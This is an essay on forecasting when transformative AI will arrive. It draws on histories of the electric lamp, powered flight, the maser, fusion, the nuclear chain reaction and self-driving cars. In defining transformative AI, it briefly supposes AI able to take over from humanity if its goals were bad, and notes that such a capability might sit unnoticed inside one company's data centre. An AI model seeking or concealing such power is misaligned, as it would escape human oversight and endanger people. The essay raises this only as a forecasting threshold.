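# Does the timing of transformative AI depend on technological maturity?

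## What does it mean to say that transformative AI must wait for the technology to mature?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but many forecasters assume that it will come once the technology is mature, meaning that it works reliably and cheaply enough for its intended use. They then look for signs of how far off that is, such as the computing power available for training AI models or the length of the tasks that models can finish. The idea is appealing because steam engines, aeroplanes and electric lamps all spent years as curiosities before anyone could rely on them, and their big effects came afterwards. Whether forecasters can use the technology's progress to date the change is a separate question, and the answer depends first on which change they have in mind.

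### Which change?

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller, perhaps because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than any effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

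Karnofsky thought his short definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a longer one. An AI system would probably qualify as transformative if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some other world-changing technology. It would also qualify if it could do, unaided and for about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI could count too, if it became the main driver of a transition as large as the industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is still far from obvious how such advances would add up to change on that scale. The objection seems fair, and the longer definition doesn't really resolve it.

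The two definitions could also be met at different dates, because the short one is about a change in the world, while the tests about scientists and jobs are about what a system can do. A system could pass the jobs test while nearly everybody is still at work. Muehlhauser notes in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact to happen within the period it was forecasting, only that the impact might be more or less locked in by then.

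The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, sets his threshold at civilisational change and gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because it matters most for planning, since work that produces results only afterwards is likely to be disrupted. These examples could occur at different times. The ability to take over might exist inside one company's data centre before anybody outside noticed, but AI can't make half of all people unemployable until employers have bought and deployed the systems.

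The choice of threshold changes the forecast date, sometimes by a lot. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives forecasts for two thresholds. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Ord's median for his own version of transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. Some of that gap is real disagreement and some comes from using different thresholds, but it is hard to tell from the published numbers how much each contributes.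 *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), lists half a dozen end points that people mean when they talk about timelines, from the first system with some particular ability to the death of every human being.

The terms are still useful despite this. Ord compares the situation to hikers looking up at a mountain that disappears into cloud. It makes sense for them to plan in the valley for being inside the cloud, even though none of them will be able to name the step at which they entered it.

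### Five stages, and a lamp

A second source of confusion is that people conflate the stages a technology goes through between the initial idea and its effects on the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames this habit for many "outrageously wrong" predictions. It helps to distinguish five stages, which are easy to see in the history of the incandescent lamp because long gaps separated them.

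1. Technical feasibility. Somebody could build a working example with existing knowledge, parts and tools. An incandescent lamp is a conductor that glows when a current heats it, so the main thing it needed was a steady current. Alessandro Volta's battery supplied one in 1800, and by 1802 Humphry Davy had made a strip of platinum glow in London.
2. First working example. Somebody actually builds the thing. By the 1840s inventors had lamps of a sort, and Frederick de Moleyns patented one with an evacuated glass bulb in 1841. Such lamps failed quickly, and current from batteries cost far too much for ordinary lighting.
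3. Practical product. The thing works reliably and cheaply enough for people to buy and use it. For the lamp this took a much better vacuum, which Hermann Sprengel's mercury pump of 1865 made possible, and a better filament. Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States both had carbon lamps by 1879. Edison's team went from a filament that lasted a little over half a day to filaments that lasted more than a thousand hours in about a year.
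4. Wide use. Edison's Pearl Street station in Manhattan began supplying current in 1882, at first to a few hundred lamps. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, and about two thirds in 1930.
5. Changed economy. People reorganise work and life around the technology, with night shifts, late shopping and factories that no longer need gas flames to see by. This stage is hard to date, partly because the lamp's effects are tangled up with those of the electric motor.

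1802, 1841, 1879 and 1930 are all defensible dates for the arrival of the electric lamp, depending on which stage of its development counts as arrival. Brooks lists domestic electrification among the technologies that each took over fifty years of continuous large-scale deployment to reshape the economy. This figure is a rule of thumb, and he gives no dates for it. Container shipping, also on his list, began in 1956 and had remade the world's big ports in well under fifty years. Even so, the date of one stage is a poor guide to the date of another unless there is reason to think the gap is small.

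*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, describes a similar sequence for AI. Language models are the underlying method, and an AI code editor is a product built from them. Early adopters are individuals who build simple apps with such tools. Adaptation comes next, and Narayanan's example is extremely personalised software. He stresses the gap between models and products, since a model's good score does not show whether a product built on it is useful. A forecaster who sees a model pass a hard exam has learned something about the second stage in the list above, but perhaps little about the third.

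Maturity in the ordinary sense belongs to the third stage, and a technology can only be mature for a particular use. In 1882 the electric lamp was mature for lighting an office a few streets from the Pearl Street power station, but nowhere near mature for lighting a farmhouse thirty miles from the nearest generator, because the cost of the cable would have bankrupted the farmer. Similarly, an AI model that makes a mistake in one job out of ten may be good enough to draft code that an engineer will check, but far too unreliable to run a pharmacy alone.

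The word has another meaning in writing about the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" for a condition in which a civilisation's capabilities are close to the most that is feasible. In the ordinary sense, a technology is mature when it is good enough for a particular job. Edison's lamp was good enough to sell in the 1880s, although a modern LED gives roughly fifty times as much light for the same power. No civilisation on Earth has ever been mature in Bostrom's sense. Transformative AI would presumably come well before that condition and help to bring it about, so the claim that such AI must wait for maturity would be close to backwards in his sense. From here on, "maturity" has only the ordinary sense.

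### A weak claim and a strong claim

People who say that transformative AI must wait for the technology to mature could be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that the transition will not happen until AI is mature for whichever use drives it. The strong claim is that the date of maturity predicts the date of the transition. Forecasters need the strong claim, but much of the intuitive support, such as the fact that nobody flew the Atlantic in a glider, is for the weak one.

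The weak claim does not imply the strong one. If the transition cannot come before maturity, then the date of maturity is only the earliest possible date for the transition. The transition could come one year later, or sixty years later, or never. To get an expected date, a forecaster must also assume that the wait after maturity is short, or at least that its length is predictable. Offices near Pearl Street had electric light in 1882, but in the mid-1930s only about one in ten American farms had electricity, even though the lamps on sale by then were much better than those Edison's first customers had.

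The strong claim could also, in principle, be true without the weak one. If new technologies reliably began to change the economy a couple of years before they worked well, maturity would be a fairly good indicator of when the change began without being a precondition for it.

How plausible the weak claim is also depends on the threshold. Karnofsky's jobs test requires the AI to do the work for about what a human would cost, so some degree of maturity is necessary by definition. Ord's takeover example has no cost requirement. An AI system might in principle be able to seize power while being too erratic for anyone to trust it to manage their finances.

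People also have to make the forecast before they can see that the technology is mature. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. Although he had been the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions, he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. One case can't establish that nobody ever dates a technology correctly, but Szilard was about as well placed to do so as a forecaster can be.

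### The parts of a maturity-based forecast

A maturity-based forecast dates a change by estimating when a technology, or an input it needs, will reach a required level. It has three parts: the required level, the trend towards it, and the lag between reaching it and the change the forecaster cares about. The forecast date is when the trend reaches the required level, plus the lag. Forecasts of AI based on computing power put numbers on each part. Any one part can be wrong while the other two are right.

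A forecaster may get the required level of maturity wrong by setting it too high or too low, or by tracking the wrong thing. For example, someone who tracked how long lamp filaments lasted would have concluded by 1881 that electric light was ready, but by then a lack of generators and cables was holding it back in most places.

The AI Futures Project has had trouble specifying the required level of capability in its own model. It originally forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group set the required level using time horizons, which the evaluator METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. The group used these to calculate how much effective compute (training computation multiplied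 by the efficiency of the algorithms) an automated coder would need. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and extrapolate from that, and they have also tried using revenue. Their forecasts moved only slightly earlier in that update, which is somewhat reassuring, though several measures can agree and all be tracking the wrong thing.

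A wrong trend is easier to spot, at least afterwards. The incandescent lamp improved so little between 1841 and the early 1870s that a straight extrapolation would have put a usable one very far off, but better pumps overturned that forecast within a few years. With AI, the worry is that the technology speeds up its own development. Three months after the AI Futures Project published its model, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this would put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of the *AI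 2027* scenario. Lifland's median date for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters could see the earlier trend all along but had no way to know when it would change.

Another mistake is to use the wrong lag. Brooks and Mowshowitz seem flatly opposed, but they are timing different things. Brooks thinks that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes twenty years or more to scale up, because a great many businesses have to adopt it and most would rather not change how they work. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991, and by his account Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Mowshowitz is timing one company that uses its own product on itself. He expects that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that can do all white-collar work, because its owner would set it to building better AI. Both could be right, and which lag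 governs the date of transformative AI depends partly on where the threshold is set and partly on whether AI faces the same economic delays as steam and electricity. There can also be a long lag before there is a product to adopt, such as the almost forty years between Davy's glowing platinum and de Moleyns's patent.

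## How long do inventions take to appear once they are possible?

The electric lamp appeared almost forty years after it became feasible. If that delay is typical, knowing when a technology becomes feasible is little help in predicting when someone will build it. But the lamp may have been unusually slow. If the first working example normally appears within a few years, the date of feasibility is a decent guide to when it will appear.

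Jason Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of technological progress, has asked why the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine did not appear sooner. He now thinks that such questions often measure the delay from too early a date. In his model, an invention must be technically possible and must also have a market, meaning that somebody can make it at a price others will pay. Only a delay after both conditions are met needs explaining.

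He used to be puzzled, for example, that navies didn't have flag-based messaging systems until the late 1700s, since the idea is simple and the need was obvious. Then he read an essay by the historian Anton Howes and realised that sailors needed telescopes to read the flags at a distance, so the systems became possible much later than he had thought.

Even when an invention is both possible and wanted, it takes time to appear. Somebody has to get the idea, drop other work, find money and then work through failed attempts. Crawford expects this wait to shrink as research effort, markets and communication grow. He regards many years as normal for a recent invention, several decades for one from the 18th or 19th century, and centuries for anything older. He can't immediately think of a gap that his model doesn't explain, but this is weak evidence for the model. Few gaps could contradict a model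 that allows for centuries of waiting, and it is easy to say afterwards that nobody wanted an invention that nobody made. The model does suggest that the wait for an AI breakthrough should be short by historical standards, because so many people are working on AI and so many customers want it, but it doesn't specify when that wait begins.

### Feasibility dates for 190 inventions

Crawford's examples are inventions that somebody had already found puzzling, so they probably include more than their share of slow ones. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, tried to avoid this by starting from a list that other people had drawn up for another purpose. He took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and kept those from 1800 to 1970, about 190 in all. He had first used the list in 2025, for an essay called *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*

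In 2026 Potter asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 how much earlier a skilled team could have built each invention, given five years to do it. He asked for two dates: the "earliest plausible" date, when such a team might first have succeeded, perhaps with difficulty and some luck, and a later "earliest straightforward" date, when the necessary knowledge and parts were available and the team could have expected to succeed. Potter published the prompt and the full answer for every invention, so readers can check the reasoning behind each date.

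The exercise produced dates for 166 of the inventions. Of these, 90% appeared within 50 years of the earliest straightforward date, and more than half within 10. The gaps were shorter after 1900, which fits Crawford's guess that the normal wait has fallen from decades to years. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, finds it reassuring that most useful technologies arrive quite quickly once they are possible.

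The other 10%, about 16 or 17 inventions, waited more than half a century. Tabarrok describes the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very far behind their time, and the Jacquard loom and canning as quite far behind. The first stethoscopes were little more than tubes, which a Roman carpenter could have made. Chemists had known how to make ether for about three hundred years before surgeons began using it as an anaesthetic in the 1840s. Lack of demand is unlikely to explain that delay, since amputation without anaesthesia was agonizing. A forecaster who knew only that the median lag was under ten years would have had no reason to expect delays this long.

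Potter also distinguished scientific bottlenecks, where inventors don't know how some part of nature behaves, from technological ones, where they understand enough but lack a material, component or tool. The transistor had a technological bottleneck for a while. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, but he almost certainly couldn't have made one that worked with the materials of the time. Technological bottlenecks are easier to forecast because components often improve along a measurable trend, whereas nobody can plot progress towards a discovery without knowing what it will be.

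The dates are a language model's judgements, and hindsight could bias them in either direction because the model's training data covers how each invention came about. Knowing the solution makes an invention look easier than it was, which would push the feasible date too early and make the gap look too long. But histories of technology often present each invention as the natural next step after the one before, and a model trained on them may treat the last precursor as indispensable, which would make the gap look too short. The list also omits the inventions with the longest lags, those that have been feasible since 1850 but that nobody has thought of yet, because a study of successful inventions cannot include them.

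Potter also asked about building a working example, which is an easier test than Crawford's. Crawford doesn't count a device as an invention until it is powerful, efficient and reliable enough for practical use, so Potter's short gaps are weak evidence of how long people waited for an invention in Crawford's sense.

### Powered flight

The aeroplane is one invention that appeared soon after it became feasible. Tabarrok gives the late 1880s as the earliest possible date for powered flight, and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, about fifteen years later. Inventors first needed an engine with enough power for its weight. A heavier engine adds to the load on the wings, which increases drag, so the aeroplane needs more power to fly. If the engine is too heavy for the power it produces, the aeroplane can't take off.

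In September 1901, Octave Chanute, a glider builder and president of the Western Society of Engineers, introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture to the society, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. He recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and gas engines much more. By 1901, steam engines weighed 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines between 12½ and 15. The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane had about 12 horsepower and weighed roughly 750 pounds with the pilot aboard. At 60 pounds per horsepower, its engine alone would have weighed 720 pounds.

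These figures cast doubt on the feasibility date in Potter's study, which assumes that a light enough engine appeared around 1880. Chanute may have been thinking of engines in ordinary use and ignoring specially built light ones. But if he was right, the engine was ready only in the 1890s, and the lag was perhaps less than ten years. The lag is short either way. However, a disagreement of five or ten years about one date is as large as the typical gap in the study, so the finding that over half the inventions came within ten years is probably less reliable than it looks.

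A light engine was not enough. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown steam-powered models without a pilot in 1896. In an article for *McClure's Magazine*, part of which the Library of America (2013) has reprinted, he said he had shown that mechanical flight was practicable. He expected others to handle "the commercial and practical development of the idea", and thought that the "great universal highway overhead" would soon open. He later accepted $50,000 from the War Department to build a version that could carry a man. His assistant Charles Manly produced an engine for it that delivered about 50 horsepower and weighed some 200 pounds. The machine fell into the Potomac River immediately after launch in October 1903, and again in December. The usual explanations are a weak frame and problems with the launching gear, but Manly, who was at the controls, had also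 never flown anything before.

The Wrights concentrated instead on balancing and steering. Wilbur told the engineers that flight involved three difficulties: the wings, the power, and balancing and steering once in the air. He considered the first two already solved to a certain extent. Some years before, he said, a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. He evidently meant the steam-powered giant that Hiram Maxim tested in 1894. Otto Lilienthal, the German pioneer whom Wilbur admired most, had made about two thousand glides before one of them killed him. By the brothers' reckoning, this came to only five hours in the air over five years, which would be too little practice even for riding a bicycle in a crowded street.

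So the Wright brothers began with gliders and left the engine until last. The pilot lay flat, twisted the wings to keep the machine level and moved a small surface in front to point it up or down. The engine they added weighed about 180 pounds and produced 12 horsepower. At 15 pounds per horsepower, it was at the heavy end of the range Chanute had quoted two years earlier and nearly four times as heavy for its power as Langley's engine. They made their first powered flight nine days after Langley's second crash.

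Someone who had tracked engine weights through the 1890s and forecast flight for around 1900 would have been fairly close. But Langley had watched the same engines improve, and in 1897 he thought the hard part was over. In the same month as Wilbur's lecture, the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?* that the airship depended first of all on whether people could make the necessary scientific discoveries. In Potter's terms, he mistook a technological bottleneck for a scientific one. Newcomb also thought that clever work with the existing means and forms of force would keep failing, as it had in the past. Scientific American reminded its readers of this prediction in 1911, after Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in a machine that used no new force or material.

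In 1901 Wilbur Wright knew what was still missing for flight and was about as close to solving it as anyone alive, but he seems to have had no idea that it would take only two more years. That August, he and Orville went home from North Carolina discouraged. Their wings were giving about a third of the lift they had calculated, though he would still describe the wings as more or less solved in his lecture a few weeks later. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes his later account, in which he predicted that men would fly some day but not in the brothers' lifetime. In a 1908 speech in Paris he remembered saying fifty years, while Orville remembered a thousand. This was a remark to his brother when he was tired, not a considered forecast, and nobody wrote it down at the time. Yet in the September lecture he told the engineers that once somebody had worked out balance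 and steering, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

The Wrights' control system consisted mostly of wires, wood and cloth, and someone might have invented something like it decades earlier if people had spent more time on gliders and less on engines. The engine, rather than control, would then have been the last obstacle to powered flight. Which obstacle comes last depends partly on what people choose to work on, and a forecaster can't infer that from the state of the component technologies.

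### The maser

The maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, shows how much the length of a lag depends on where one starts counting. It amplifies microwaves by stimulated emission, in which a passing wave prompts an energised molecule to release its energy as more of the same wave. Albert Einstein described the effect in 1917. Physicists were steering beams of atoms with magnetic fields in the 1920s, and in 1934 two researchers at the University of Michigan measured how ammonia gas absorbs microwaves. The first maser used the reverse process, making ammonia emit microwaves, and Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University got it working in 1954.

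The maser's lag is 37 years counted from Einstein's paper, 20 from the ammonia measurements, and nine from 1945, when wartime radar work had left laboratories with plenty of good microwave equipment and physicists who knew how to use it. A study would class the maser as a prompt invention if it counted from 1945, but would place it well toward the long tail of slow inventions if it counted from Einstein's paper.

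A common explanation for the delay is that the physicists who understood stimulated emission weren't thinking about amplifiers, while the engineers who built amplifiers didn't know much quantum theory. Townes knew both, having worked on radar at Bell Laboratories during the war. If this is right, what was missing in 1935 was mainly someone with both skills, which a chart of technological progress made at the time would probably have left out. Even towards the end, two eminent colleagues at Columbia, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, urged Townes to give the project up because they were sure it wouldn't work.

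### Inventing the same thing at the same time

Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, working in Moscow, came up with the principle of the maser at about the same time as Townes. Coincidences like this are a separate kind of evidence, because they don't depend on estimates of when an invention became feasible. If people who know nothing of each other's work produce the same thing within a few years, their circumstances had probably made it possible, and it would probably have appeared without any one of them.

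In the classic collection, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and don't depend on a single inventor, but also that inventions are unknowable in advance. People who cite the paper in support of forecasting seem to give this last conclusion too little weight.

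In a 2025 essay, Potter looked for the same pattern in his list of 190 inventions. He found that 105 had attracted more than one plausible attempt or serious description, and in 72 cases more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The share with some kind of multiple effort hardly changed between 1800 and 1970. The legal scholar Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He writes that, according to surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all were invented simultaneously or nearly so by more than one inventor. He adds that many of the exceptions came from an accident or a failed experiment.

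Kevin Kelly's chapter *Convergence* gives perhaps the clearest example, because secrecy kept the inventors apart. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently worked out the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Only two of the teams used the formula in their experiments, and only one of those built a bomb. The conditions for the idea existed in several countries at once, but this did not mean that all of them would build the weapon.

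Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who found that the frequencies with which two, three or more people make the same discovery closely follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small chance of hitting a given target. If a thousand people in the dark each grab at random for one of a thousand ripe apples, there is on average one hand per apple, and the chance that exactly *k* hands reach a particular apple is about *e*⁻¹/*k*!. About 368 apples get no hand, another 368 get one, and the remaining 264 get two or more. So about 42% of the 632 apples that anyone finds have more than one finder, even though nobody planned it and over a third of the ripe apples are missed. Potter's share of multiple successes was 38%. The closeness may be a coincidence, but the example shows that frequent simultaneous invention is compatible with a large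 role for luck.

Kelly thinks the pattern of multiple discovery supports inevitability, but Simonton disagrees. In his 1978 paper, summarised in *Abstracts 1-199*, he argued that technical progress is largely indeterminate, and that the "great genius" theory and social determinism are equally hard to defend. A year later he tested three explanations on 579 cases of multiple discovery. Chance explained them best, followed by the state of the times and then genius. Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, adds that many supposedly simultaneous discoveries were not simultaneous. In one study, a fifth were made within a year of each other, but more than a third were a decade or more apart. The evidence still suggests that conditions matter more than individuals, in that they determine which inventions are possible. It gives much weaker support to the idea that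 somebody will make a given invention on schedule.

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the lists prove simultaneous discovery happens but can't show how common it is, because their compilers went looking for examples. Studies that start from a whole population find far less of it. In a 1966 survey of academics, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. Later work on protein structures found that 2.9% had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of patents.

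Clancy calculates that if the first discoverer of an idea dropped out, and somebody else had a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the idea would more likely than not still be unpublished twenty years later. He thinks important ideas would be found sooner because they attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, there is a 12% chance that it will still be undiscovered after twenty years.

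This makes the lists less misleading than they first appear, at least for famous inventions that people badly wanted before anyone had made them, such as the aeroplane. Capable AI is plainly one of these, and if one company abandoned it, others would continue. Clancy worries more about ideas whose importance people recognise only afterwards, since few researchers are looking for them and a missed one may go undiscovered for a long time. If transformative AI still needs an idea of that kind, the number of people working on AI is a poor guide to how soon one of them will have it.

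## When have forecasters expected a technology too early, and when too late?

Langley was too optimistic about powered flight, and Newcomb was too pessimistic. People have made both mistakes about many other technologies. For a forecast based on technological maturity, it matters whether they misjudged a technological bottleneck or a scientific one, because forecasters can often track technological bottlenecks but nobody can track scientific ones.

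### The right idea in the wrong decade

Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab described what its researchers were building and expecting. Gwern Branwen reread it decades later for the essay *Timing Technology* and kept recognising technologies that are now ordinary, such as broadband and smartphones. The people in the book expected the right technologies but misjudged their timing by a few years or a decade, and hardly any of them made a fortune from these technologies.

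Smartphones are the clearest example of a technology expected too early. General Magic helped to bring out a pocket communicator in 1994, but it cost about $800, had no fast mobile network to connect to, and sold very badly. Gwern remembers reading year after year about how wonderful a good smartphone would be, while people used the actual phones almost entirely for talking. An industry observer interviewed in 2013 recalled expecting smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and being disappointed repeatedly until they suddenly did. Apple's iPhone came out in 2007, and latecomers Apple and Google got most of the rewards.

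Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair could try a videophone, and AT&T began selling a service in Pittsburgh in 1970 for $160 a month. Few people wanted it at that price. The videophone became a standard example of engineers misjudging the public, and people explained that nobody would put on makeup to answer the telephone. In 2012, Gwern watched an aunt video chat with her daughter on an iPhone and concluded that the old videophones hadn't been good enough. It is hard to tell from sales figures alone whether a product is unwanted or just isn't ready.

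Virtual reality took longer still. People foresaw it in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens could do it well. Jaron Lanier, who tried to sell it in the 1980s and 1990s, blames the delay on the cost of sensors, displays and especially batteries. He thinks the early attempts probably cost more, after inflation, than Facebook paid in 2014 for Oculus, the company behind the Rift headset. Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus, says somebody could have built the Rift for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 by mid-2008, but nobody was looking. Oculus showed its headset to the public in 2012, so by his account it came about four years late. His account calls for some caution, since a founder has reason to exaggerate what others overlooked.

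These cases are fairly encouraging for maturity-based forecasting. Displays, batteries and data connections all got better and cheaper along trends that anyone could plot, and a forecaster who had asked when a decent headset would cost $500 might have done much better than the enthusiasts. Luckey suggests that VR researchers rarely made such forecasts in public because none of them wanted to publish a paper concluding that the field was useless for now and that they shouldn't have jobs for twenty years. Gwern is more pessimistic. He thinks a trend like the falling cost of computing can fix the date only to within a decade or so, which is of little use to somebody deciding when to start a company.

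The failed companies also make the forecasts look worse than they were. When the winner takes nearly the whole market, a founder may reasonably try an idea that has a 5% chance of being ripe. If twenty founders do this, about nineteen will fail and in hindsight seem to have expected the technology too early, even though each may have judged the odds correctly.

People in a field can also be wrong about which input is holding it back. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll in which most of his colleagues expected human-level AI in ten to a hundred years. He added that they broadly agreed hardware wasn't the main obstacle. Gwern estimates that the hardware of the time was at least a million times too weak.

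### Fusion power

Fusion is the best-known technology that people have repeatedly expected too early. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The difficulty was keeping a gas at a hundred million degrees dense enough for long enough. Physicists had a good measure of their progress in the triple product, which is the gas's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat.

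From the late 1960s to the late 1990s, the best triple product, a measure of fusion performance, doubled about every two years. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. Anyone extending the trend would have expected break-even within a few years, but the trend stopped. The next step needed a far larger machine, ITER, which its seven partners agreed to build only in 2006 and don't expect to start using for research until 2034. An American laboratory passed break-even in December 2022 by firing lasers at a pellet of fuel, but no power station sells fusion electricity yet. The experiment released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

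American government planners had made a more careful forecast in 1976. They gave a different date for a demonstration plant under each of several budgets. They expected one in about 1990 if researchers got as much money as they could usefully spend, and possibly never if funding stayed at its existing level. Congress didn't fund the faster schedules, so it would be unfair to call that forecast too early. For fusion, at least, the date depended as much on funding as on physics, and a chart of the triple product doesn't show funding.

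### The nuclear chain reaction

The most famous case of a technology that experts expected too late also comes from nuclear physics. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and, irritated, began looking for a way to prove him wrong. According to the usual story he had the answer the next morning, though historians dispute the timing and how much he had worked out. His idea was a chain reaction in which a nucleus that absorbed one neutron would give off two, and each of these could set off another nucleus, so the number of reacting nuclei would double at every step. After eighty doublings, the number would be about 10²⁴, roughly as many nuclei as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

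Rutherford was largely right about the methods he knew. Physicists then released nuclear energy by firing particles at atoms, but most of the particles missed, so they used far more energy than they got back. A forecaster who had plotted the ratio of energy released to energy used would have agreed with him. Nobody knew in 1933 that a uranium nucleus can split and release more neutrons when it absorbs one, so no measure of maturity could have taken this into account.

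Even Szilard spent years testing elements such as beryllium and indium without finding one that could sustain a chain reaction. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty that there was no longer any point in keeping his patent secret. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon realised that the nucleus had split in two. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without noticing, so the equipment to produce fission existed years before anyone understood what it was doing.

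Once physicists knew about fission, they could measure how close they were to a working reactor. A chain reaction sustains itself if each generation of neutrons produces at least as many in the next, so the ratio between generations must reach 1. Fermi built a series of test piles of uranium and graphite and inferred from them the ratio for a pile of unlimited size. It rose from 0.87 in 1941 to 1.007 by July 1942, mostly because his suppliers learned to make purer materials. The first reactor ran in Chicago that December. His figures would have been an excellent basis for a forecast, but they gave little more than a year's warning, and almost nobody could see them because of wartime secrecy.

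Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have both used this history to argue that experts' dismissals of a technology deserve little trust. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to them, argues that the history is less clear than they suggest. In 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but when asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Events with a ten percent chance do happen, so he may not have been mistaken. The reply also points out that Rutherford's forecast helped bring about its own failure by provoking Szilard, which makes the failure less surprising. One commenter drew the opposite lesson, that technology must be very hard to predict if a dismissal can set off the discovery that refutes it. This seems right, since Rutherford could not have allowed for Szilard's angry reaction.

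### The self-driving car

Forecasters have expected the self-driving car both too early and too late. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer in Munich, had a van driving itself on a stretch of autobahn at about 60 miles an hour. In 1995 another of his vehicles drove itself for about 95% of a trip from Munich to Denmark. Companies needed another quarter of a century to deal with the rest, so anyone who took 95% to mean nearly finished, and expected driverless cars before 2000, would have been too early.

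Brooks thinks the public began to see driverless cars as practical only in 2007, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for them through mock city streets on a disused air base in California. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course. Google started its own project two years later. Its leader, Chris Urmson, and Tesla's Elon Musk both went on to set deadlines that they missed. Urmson said in 2015 that his son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years and that the team was committed to making sure he didn't get one. Musk said at the end of 2015 that Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy, and in 2019 that more than a million Teslas would be able to work as robotaxis in 2020.

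Brooks, one of the sceptics, published dated predictions on his website on 1 January 2018. One was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. At the start of 2025 Brooks conceded that this looked much like what he had predicted for 2032, although people still helped the cars remotely. He had been right that the promises of 2015 to 2020 were far too early, but his own date was about eight years too late.

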